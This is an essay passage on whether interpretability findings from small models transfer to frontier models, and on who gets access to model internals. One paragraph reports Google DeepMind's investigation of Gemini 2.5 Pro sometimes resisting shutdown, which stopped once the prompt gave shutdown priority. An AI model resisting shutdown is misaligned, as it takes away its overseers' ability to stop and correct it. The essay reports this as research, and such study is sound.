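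Anthropic's researchers started with one- and two-layer transformers and now mostly publish on Claude models. Google DeepMind attributes much of the success of Lindsey's team to its being among the first to examine each new frontier model, with access to private data such as reinforcement learning transcripts. This is the best argument for giving outsiders access, because if new behaviour appears first in the most capable models, people who can't see inside them can study it only after someone else has described it.

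However, access to a model's internals doesn't guarantee that they will be useful. When Google DeepMind investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted being shut down, it found white-box methods resource-intensive and began by reading the model's written reasoning. The model seemed confused about whether to finish its task or allow the shutdown. Once the prompt made clear that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so the team didn't need to examine its internals.

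Some researchers think this practical turn goes too far. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that important scientific advances often come from curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories. On that view, a small model that someone could understand completely might be worth studying even with no immediate application.

Sharkey and colleagues list interpretability "on a broader range of models and model families" among the field's open problems. Sharkey's co-authors include Nanda and Arthur Conmy from Google DeepMind and Lindsey and Joshua Batson from Anthropic, though they state that the paper doesn't necessarily reflect each author's views. A broader range would especially help answer the architecture question, which nobody can settle by studying ever larger models of one family.

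Barez and colleagues are more pessimistic about scale. They write that methods such as probes, which need little computation and are fairly robust, often give only a coarse understanding, while finer methods such as circuit discovery can take more computation than is practical for a frontier model. If they are right, detailed explanations will continue to come mostly from small models, whether or not those explanations carry over.

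### What evidence would change these views

The case for small models would be much stronger if researchers used them to correctly predict findings in a frontier model before examining it. The best tests would involve abilities that grow with model size, since researchers already expect agreement on easy tasks. If predictions repeatedly failed on tasks that small models do perfectly, that would be equally informative, because it would undermine the most plausible reason for findings to carry over.

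Google DeepMind has said it would return to more ambitious methods if they outperformed simple ones on a practical task. A technique developed on GPT-2 small could meet that standard if it beat probes and steering on a current model.

The argument that discovery requires frontier access would weaken if people with only open models kept finding important mechanisms first. In at least one partial example, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues found features for known and unknown names in small Gemma and Llama models a few months before Anthropic described a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. But researchers described introspection and evaluation awareness in Claude before they studied them in open models.

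More similarity scores would add little support for the convergence hypothesis, because untrained models already score so high. Evidence would be more convincing if researchers used a late-layer mechanism in one model to correctly predict the effect of changing its counterpart in another.
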